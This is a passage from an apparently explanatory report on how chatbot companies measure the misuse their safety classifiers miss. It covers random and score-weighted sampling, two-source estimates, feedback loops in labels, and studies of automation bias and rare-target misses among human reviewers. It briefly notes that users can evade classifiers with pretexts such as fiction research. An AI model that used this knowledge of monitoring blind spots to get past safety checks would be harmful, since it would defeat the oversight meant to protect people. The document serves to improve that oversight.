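Most months would therefore turn up nothing, but one such month is weak evidence that the unflagged conversations are all harmless. If a fraction p of them is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3, so if reviewers read n conversations and find no harm, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for p is about 3/n, for n larger than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons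 who were claiming complication rates of zero.

Reviewers who read 1,000 conversations a day read 30,000 in thirty days. If they find no violations, the miss rate p could still be as high as 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is about 100 misses a day in 999,000 conversations. A month without finding a violation therefore can't rule out a classifier that misses more than half of them, such as one that flags 90 a day and misses 100.

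That calculation assumes the reader recognizes every violation in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If readers miss half of the violations, the limit doubles to about 200 a day. A reader who wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will also report one false violation a day, or about 100 for each real one, so somebody has to recheck every report.

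Reading random conversations can therefore slowly measure how much misuse the classifier misses, but it prevents hardly any of it. It also means reading the private conversations of people who haven't been flagged as suspicious, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong.

Companies can get more out of each reading by choosing the sample with the classifier's help. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. In its usual setting, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to:

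number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. When estimating the total, the system weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a violation that was unlikely to be sampled counts for many others like it. Across three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times.

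For private chats, which usually have only one viewer, the classifier's score mostly determines which conversations reviewers see. The highest-scoring unflagged conversations have middling scores, just below the threshold. Suppose that 20,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations have middling scores and contain eight of the ten misses, while the other 979,000 have low scores and contain two. If reviewers read 800 middling-scoring conversations and 200 low-scoring ones each day, they will find a miss among the middling-scoring ones about every three days, compared with one miss of any kind every 100 days before.

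This sampling is a weaker check on violations that the classifier confidently scored as harmless. A month of it covers only 6,000 low-scoring conversations. Even if they are all clean, by the rule of three there could still be about 490 misses a day in that group. They probably include conversations from any user who has learned to call an attack "the recital". Dobi and colleagues also found in a simulation that relying too heavily on the score backfires. Raising it to the fourth power made the uncertainty range 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score.

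*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes using the scores of all content, along with human labels for a small part of it. The method estimates the share of violations at each score, then adds up the expected violations across the platform. It has the same weakness if few labelled items have low scores.

Another option is to have a language model read the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe an Anthropic system of the same name that summarizes conversations and groups similar ones. They took a random sample of conversations, whether or not the safety classifiers had flagged them, and had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

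The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and their disagreements pointed to possible errors. The classifiers flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with résumés or with statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

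This would cost an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or under $500 for the million in the example. But Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the truth for this comparison. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) has since described the company's classifiers as Claude models too. If the rating model and the classifiers share a blind spot, both will miss the same conversations, and the comparison will show nothing unusual. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio can't prove a behavior is absent, and that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

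### Estimating misses from two sources

A company can also use the overlap between two separate sources to estimate how much misuse it is missing, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose the classifier has flagged 90 known violations, and outside tips identify 20, of which 18 are among the 90. The tips suggest that the classifier catches 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, so:

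total ≈ (found by classifier × found by tips) ÷ found by both = 90 × 20 ÷ 18 = 100

The estimate is that the classifier missed 10 violations, including eight that nobody has found at all.

The formula is only correct if the sources are independent, meaning that a violation the classifier flags is neither more nor less likely to produce a tip. Both may easily find blatant violations. If all 20 tips were about flagged cases, the formula would give a total of 90 and no misses. If tips came mainly from areas where the classifier is weak and only 10 overlapped, the total would be 180. The company can't tell from the overlap alone which situation it is in.

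Reviewers in a serial queue can't serve as the second source. The classifier flagged all 81 of the violations they confirm, so the formula gives 90 × 81 ÷ 81 = 90, which again means no misses. The formula would show no misses however bad the classifier was.

Differences among reviewers can help show what reviewers miss among the cases in their queue. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences in decision-makers' rules, which mean that one person may label a case that another would leave unlabelled. If cases go to reviewers more or less at random, comparing strict reviewers with lenient ones gives some idea of what the lenient ones let through. This doesn't extend to conversations that no reviewer receives.

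### Routes that bypass the classifier

User reports, outside tips and threat investigations can bring reviewers cases that the classifier scored as harmless. These routes therefore run parallel to the classifier, though each covers only part of the traffic.

On social networks, user reports are the most established of these routes. The Integrity Institute, an organization for people who work on platform safety, writes that users almost always notice a problem before the platform does. Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand* describes a survey in which online service providers rated user reporting the most useful way to detect most kinds of abuse. The exceptions were spam, child sexual abuse imagery and other child exploitation. Providers strongly preferred automated scanning for the imagery.

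User reports work best when the person who sees the harm objects to it, as a victim of harassment does. People who went looking for prohibited material have little reason to report it. Dobi and colleagues give this as one reason to measure violations by sampling, and they found that the measured rate of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Reports reveal much less misuse in private chats, where the misuser is usually the only witness. But a parent may find a conversation on a child's phone, a user may object to something the chatbot produced, and the target of a scam may guess that a chatbot wrote it. Some features are also more public than the chat window. OpenAI lets users flag items in ChatGPT and in its GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of the chatbot, and it accepts reports from anyone through a web form. Anthropic's report under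 the Digital Services Act describes user reports as one of two "pillars" of its enforcement, along with proactive detection, but only for the services that fall under the act.

Outside tips can be much more informative, because the person giving one may know things that never appeared in the chat. They also often come late. In its letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI wrote that it had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, but that it discovered the Tumbler Ridge suspect's second account only after her name became public. That information came from outside the company, after the attack. OpenAI also promised to reassess periodically the thresholds its automated systems use for violence, and to do that well, it would need to know about the cases that fall below them.

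Threat investigators depend least on the classifier, since they can start from a suspicious website, a payment trail or a pattern across many accounts. OpenAI says its investigators search for activity that could be used for fraud. Anthropic's Clio showed analysts a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so even a perfect classifier that judged each conversation separately would have passed them all. Investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

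Investigations are also selective. Investigators find misuse where they choose to look, and a coordinated network leaves far more traces than one person acting alone. A long list of exposed networks is therefore good evidence that investigations can find networks, but very little evidence about how well they find lone users.

### When reviewers' decisions train the classifier

Developers often improve a classifier by training it on people's decisions. If those decisions are about cases from the classifier's own queue, the training can make the two channels more alike.

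In the example, reviewers confirm 81 violations that day and mistakenly dismiss nine harmful conversations, which are then labelled harmless in the training data. The ten harmful conversations that the classifier missed have no labels, or are also labelled harmless if the developer assumes that anything unflagged is safe. So 19 of the 100 harmful conversations either add nothing to the classifier's training or train it to treat harmful conversations as harmless.

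Suppose the nine mistakes are all of one kind, such as questions about explosives presented as research for a novel. After training on these labels, the classifier stops flagging that kind. The next day it flags 81 harmful conversations instead of 90, and the reviewers confirm all 81. If the company relies on the automatic block, it now stops nine fewer violations. The reviewers also no longer see the cases that could have shown them their mistake. A manager who looked only at the queue would still conclude that the system had improved, because agreement between the reviewers and the classifier on harmful flags has risen from 90 to 100 percent, and there may be fewer false alarms too.

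Labels can mislead in a subtler way when reviewers know more than the classifier. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this with models that look for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) in an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors confirm the condition with an invasive test, so the models learned only from patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

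The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5. Three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested group, major heart problems or death within 30 days. Still, a score below 0.5 means that the models tended to rank untested patients in the wrong order.

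Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A doctor who sees a normal ECG usually orders the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have a fairly high chance of disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat normal readings as a sign of disease. That link doesn't exist among untested patients. Models trained only on forms of the disease visible on an ECG did better in the untested group, scoring between 0.680 and 0.709.

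The same thing could happen with misuse. A reviewer who has an account's whole history may rightly label "What time does the school open?" as part of a violation. If the developer then trains a classifier on that message without the history, the classifier may learn to flag ordinary questions about schools. The medical result suggests training each classifier only on violations that can be detected from its input, and leaving the rest to tools that analyze the whole account.

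De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail on labels of this kind, even when the data record everything the experts knew. They propose using cases on which experts decide consistently to fill in some of the missing labels. That works if the experts are consistently right. If every reviewer wrongly allows the novelist's request about explosives, the method would reinforce the error in the classifier.

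Training a classifier to catch the violations it misses requires labels from outside the queue, such as those from random samples and external tips. These labels are scarce. In the example, the queue supplies 81 confirmed violations a day and the random sample supplies one missed violation every 100 days, a ratio of 8,100 to 1.

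## How the machine's verdict sways the reviewer

Reviewers in a serial queue know before they open a conversation that the classifier has flagged it. They may also see a score, a category such as "violence", the conversation's place in a ranked list or a highlighted passage. Priming is the effect of seeing the machine's verdict first on a reviewer's own judgment. It can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

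Selection keeps some violations from reaching reviewers. In the cases they do read, automation bias can make them fail where the classifier fails, even though people and classifiers work in very different ways.

### Omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it. A reviewer might pass over a threat, for example, because the software didn't highlight it. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite contrary information. A reviewer who bans a crime novelist because the label reads "attack planning" has made this second error.

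Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Eighty student volunteers took part, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

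The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

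| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' total score, so a test of average performance would have favored it. But students with the aid missed almost 14 times as many of the six unannounced events as students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent accuracy on those events, although 2.44 misses in six works out at 59 percent.)

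On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken some of the responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds.

In a further experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students who worked alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment didn't test pairs who had only monitoring to do. Still, the result suggests that a company can't assume a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed if both see the same flags.

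### When the machine leaves something unmarked

The best evidence on omission errors by professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks, called prompts, on areas of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that may show cancer. A trained reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The designers meant the prompts only to draw attention to areas the reader might overlook.

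Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the software has failed. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's prompts. They did so poorly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts.

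| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The table gives a direct estimate of the conditional miss rate, here for cancers instead of violations. Of the 20 cancers that the software failed to mark, readers without prompts missed about 43 percent and readers with prompts missed about 61 percent. The software was equally inaccurate for both groups, but only one group could see its output.

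The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Experienced readers who later examined the cancers thought some were invisible on the images. When the researchers excluded six of these, the readers with prompts still recalled only 33 percent of the unmarked cancers, while the readers without prompts recalled 54 percent. The set also contained far more cancers, and far more software misses, than a screening clinic would see.

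All the readers who saw prompts had used the software in an earlier trial, where it was more reliable. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, it left about 7 to 13 mammograms unmarked, and only one or two of those showed cancer. In the new set it left 27 unmarked, and nine of those showed cancer. The readers may have learned from the trial to treat an unmarked mammogram as probably normal, which was reasonable then but not with the new set. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five said its prompts had been more useful than before.

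Misuse reviewers could be misled in the same way. If a classifier has been reliable for a year and users then find a new way around it, reviewers will still trust it because of its past record, and they will see nothing in the queue to show that it has become less reliable.

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains that an unmarked image can lead to a miss in more than one way.

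- Less search: the reader stops looking before examining the whole image.
- Use of the prompts as a diagnosis: the reader notices something suspicious, sees that the software hasn't marked it, and decides that it is harmless.
- A higher threshold: the reader expects the software to mark real cancers, and so demands stronger signs before recalling a patient without a prompt.

Some eye-tracking evidence suggests that people search less when an AI system flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, describes a study in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when an AI system wrongly gave no warning of a cancer. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. But a reader can also look straight at a tumor and discount it, so making people look at everything would solve only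 part of the problem.

Alberdi and colleagues also argue in the 2009 paper that "complacency" is often the wrong explanation. Readers can perform worse with software they distrust, because explaining away its false prompts takes time and attention. When evidence is very uncertain and no better source is available, people may rely on a tool they don't consider reliable.

### Different effects on strong and weak readers

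The earlier trial had found no significant effect of prompts on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed its data to see whether opposing effects had cancelled out in the average. Fifty readers had each judged 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with prompts and once without.

The researchers gave each cancer a difficulty, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's ability to discriminate, also without prompts, as:

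ability = share of cancers recalled − share of normal cases recalled

A reader who recalls patients at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers used regression to estimate how prompts changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of ability and difficulty.

Prompts raised the detection rate of the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). They lowered the detection rate of the six most able readers on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), from about 40 percent to about 26 percent. The lower rate is slightly below the 29 percent that the other readers detected without prompts.

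Overall, the gain was about 32 extra correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the loss was about 13 out of 89. The software had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it tended to fail on the same cases as people. It could harm the strongest readers' performance most on those cases, because they were the most likely to have found the cancer themselves.

In this exploratory analysis, the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and the finding about strong readers depends on six people. If the finding is right, it weakens the case for using human reviewers as a backup to the classifier. A developer would want its best reviewers to catch the unusual violations that the classifier handles badly, but those are the decisions that the classifier's output is most likely to make worse.

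### When the machine marks the wrong thing

Commission errors can be even more frequent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

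When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

These effects are very large, but they don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the gap could come from correct suggestions raising the radiologists' scores. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the study's figures can't be applied directly to practice.

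A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does make that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63 percent of the time without the marks and 23 percent with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

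The order in which software presents cases can also mislead people. Police laboratories search fingerprint databases with software that returns a ranked list of possible matches to a crime scene print, each with a similarity score. A human examiner then compares the candidates with the print. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 3,680 of these lists, containing 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework.

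For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) took 160 prints of medium or low quality and prepared five candidate lists for each. One list had no true match, and in the other four the match was at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Different examiners got different lists for the same print. They had to reach a conclusion on every candidate and didn't know they were in a study.

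The position of the true match in the list affected whether fingerprint examiners recognized it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, they tended to choose a candidate near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down. Raising or lowering the similarity scores had no such effect. Hiding the score from misuse reviewers may therefore help little if the queue still sorts cases by score, as OpenAI's does for flagged images. The analogy is loose, though, because only one fingerprint candidate can be the true match, while any number of cases in a misuse queue may be violations.

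### The effort of disagreeing

Rejecting the machine's verdict is often more work for reviewers than accepting it, because they may have to write a reason, enter a corrected label or ask a supervisor. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They varied three things at random: whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables,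 four of which had wrong suggestions.

Having to type in a correction made workers reject fewer of the machine's suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared in the researchers' statistical model.

In misuse review, the direction of this effect depends on which decision takes more work. If reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but must explain a dismissal, they will probably confirm more false alarms. If a ban requires a long form and a dismissal doesn't, they will probably dismiss more real violations.

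Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference to the workers' performance, but the type of error made a large one. Workers caught 82 percent of simple slips such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of those errors people would have made alone. But misuse reviewers mostly apply rules, and they rarely do anything like spotting swapped digits.

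*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies published in the previous ten years, found little support for relying on a classifier's explanations to help reviewers judge its flags. Explanations often made people more comfortable with a system without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, and so could very simple ones, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI. The review also found that professional expertise and the difficulty of checking the machine's output influence automation bias.

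A reviewer who sees a wrong mark at least knows where to check, but has to search everything to find what the machine left unmarked. This may explain why, in Skitka's experiment with pairs, telling students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

### People who resist wrong advice

People don't always follow a machine that is wrong. The strongest evidence comes from De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied real decisions by child-welfare workers who screened hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect, using a tool that gave each case a risk score. A technical fault made the tool display the wrong scores for some cases, and the researchers could later compare these with the scores it should have displayed.

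The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's allegations, which the tool didn't use, so they could judge the score against some independent information. Having such information is one of the conditions for a diverse channel. The result shows only that the workers were better than chance at telling which scores to ignore, not that they caught every wrong one.

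Training and experience can help too, though evidently not in every setting. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging were about as accurate with misleading output as with correct output. But Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and Povyakalo and colleagues found harm among the most able readers.

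Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than humans overall.

They also found signs of both tendencies in their own experiment. Some workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those who were more skeptical rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Those with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

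Skepticism was useful in that experiment partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. It would also make a reviewer look accurate in a queue where most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of a chatbot company, 910 of the 1,000 daily flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed all of them would be right 91 percent of the time but catch no violations. A company that judges reviewers by accuracy alone could reward them for ignoring the classifier.

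### Evidence from content moderation

Very few studies have tested professional misuse reviewers. The experiments described so far used students, radiologists, fingerprint examiners and online workers, and the child-welfare study used hotline staff. None of them measured how a wrong flag affects someone whose job is to review chatbot conversations.

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 participants act as moderators in real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese platform for local businesses. Participants used a five-point scale to rate which side they supported. One group worked alone, and the other saw suggestions that the researchers described as AI-generated.

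Participants who worked alone tended to favor the more powerful party in several ways, for instance when it offered compensation. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases, but they strengthened one and introduced another. Machine advice can therefore change a moderator's judgment, often for the better. But the study doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong, because the researchers deliberately used high-quality suggestions based on real moderators' judgments.

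Beck and colleagues describe a related problem among annotators, who label data for training AI systems. They cite earlier research in which annotators who worked from a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while those who worked without them made more random ones. They also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when all of them saw the same suggestions.

Suppose two misuse reviewers work separately and each wrongly upholds 10 percent of false alarms. If their errors are unrelated, they will both uphold about 1 percent of false alarms. If a misleading label from the classifier causes all of the errors, they may both uphold the same 10 percent. A manager might take their constant agreement as a sign of good training.

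### What priming does in a queue of flags

In a serial queue, the flag can prime a reviewer even without a score or label. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly notes that sorting exams by expected risk may unconsciously shift the point at which a radiologist calls an image abnormal.

Suppose the chatbot company's reviewers have been judging cases on the evidence alone, and the company then adds a prominent label and score to each case. The reviewers now lean toward "violation", confirming 95 percent of the real violations, up from 90, but dismissing only 80 percent of the false alarms, down from 95. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

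| | Reviewers judge alone | Reviewers lean toward the flag | Reviewers accept every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations confirmed, out of 90 | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| False alarms upheld, out of 910 | 46 | 182 | 910 |
| Share of upheld flags that are real | 64% | 32% | 9% |

The label helps reviewers catch five more violations, but it also leads them to wrongly flag 136 more innocent users. The ten violations that the classifier missed remain uncaught. The more closely reviewers follow the classifier, the fewer false alarms they filter out, until the result is the same as having no reviewers.

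The company's statistics could make this look like progress. Reviewers upheld 127 of the 1,000 flags before the change and 268 after it. A manager who judges the classifier by that number will think its flags have become twice as accurate. If the company trains the classifier on these verdicts, the training data will include 136 more harmless conversations labelled as violations each day.

Reviewers may also err the other way, by trusting the classifier too little. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which a reader dismisses a correct prompt because it is surrounded by obviously false ones. Someone who has seen nine false alarms for every real violation may start to treat the flag as meaningless. A score could cause both errors, making reviewers too ready to confirm a case scored 0.97 and too ready to dismiss one scored 0.61. Their verdicts would then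 follow the classifier's ranking, and they would be least likely to correct it where its scores were most wrong.

Category labels can also narrow what reviewers look for. Suppose a classifier labels a conversation "self-harm", and the reviewer finds that the user was quoting song lyrics. The reviewer correctly decides that there was no self-harm and closes the case. But because they checked only for self-harm, they miss that the user also asked how to move money out of an elderly relative's account without the bank noticing.

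Long transcripts make omission errors more likely because there is more unmarked text to search. In a 300-message conversation, for example, the classifier might highlight message 40, where the user jokes about killing his boss, but not message 260, where he asks how to find the new address of a woman who moved to get away from him. A reviewer who reads only the few messages around the joke will recognize it as a joke and dismiss the flag without seeing the later request. A model-written summary can have the same effect if it leaves out that request.

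The closest match in the mammography data is the group of 11 cancers for which the software marked only other places. Readers without prompts recalled 66 percent of them, and readers with prompts recalled 53 percent. A reader can take in the four images in a set of mammograms fairly quickly, but a reviewer might need 20 minutes to read 300 messages, so the reviewer is probably more tempted to read only the highlighted part.

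When a reviewer does this, both the classifier and the reviewer have missed the violation, although the evidence was on the reviewer's screen. The company's records will show that a person reviewed the conversation and cleared it.

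## Rare violations, workload and fading skill

The classifier's threshold also determines how common real violations are in the queue. At the chatbot company in the earlier example, 90 of the 1,000 daily flags were real violations, or 9 percent. After the company lowered its threshold, 96 of 5,000 were real violations, or about 2 percent. Raising the threshold usually gives reviewers a shorter queue with a larger share of real violations.

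The share of violations in the queue can affect reviewers even if they never see a score or a label. They learn how rare violations are by working through the queue, and people who rarely find what they are looking for tend to miss it more often when it is there.

### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. They could look for as long as they liked, but after many displays without a tool they gave up sooner. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

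In another of their experiments, some targets were more common than others. The volunteers missed 11 percent of targets that appeared in 44 percent of displays, 25 percent of those that appeared in 10 percent of displays, and 52 percent of those that appeared in 1 percent of displays. So people can miss a rare kind of target even while regularly finding common ones. Similarly, a misuse queue may contain plenty of fraud but only one request a year about a biological weapon.

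The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had also had less practice recognizing the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

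In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff questioned whether people who missed rare targets had failed to see them. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among up to 18 objects, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
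| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the differences between the three rates were no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool, but only after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. The volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained radiologists' misses.

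A later study of radiologists at work suggests that rarity does explain some missed cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

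All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so the signs of those seven were visible. Wrong recalls rose from 20 percent in the clinic to 27 percent in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. The settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argued that this should have made them less careful, if anything.

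Airport security staff also show the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reported it in people who had just finished their training. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) confirmed it in a laboratory experiment where professional screeners inspected bags for an hour.

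The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tried seven changes to the task, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was adding bursts of trials with many targets, in which people learned whether each answer was right, but this also caused more false alarms. Airports try to make threats less rare by projecting images of fictional threats onto 1 to 4 percent of bags, a form of the seeded cases discussed in a later section.

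### Why rarity raises the standard of proof

Signal detection theory separates two factors that determine a reviewer's miss rate. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell violations from harmless cases. The criterion is how much evidence they require before calling a case a violation.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets become rare. The criterion rose sharply, by a standardized difference of 1.80 (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. They found no reliable difference between professionals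 and novices.

A worked example shows why a reviewer would demand more evidence when violations are rare. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of guilt, expressed as a number, x. This number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless cases and on 2 for violations. The two curves overlap, so some violations look more innocent than some harmless cases.

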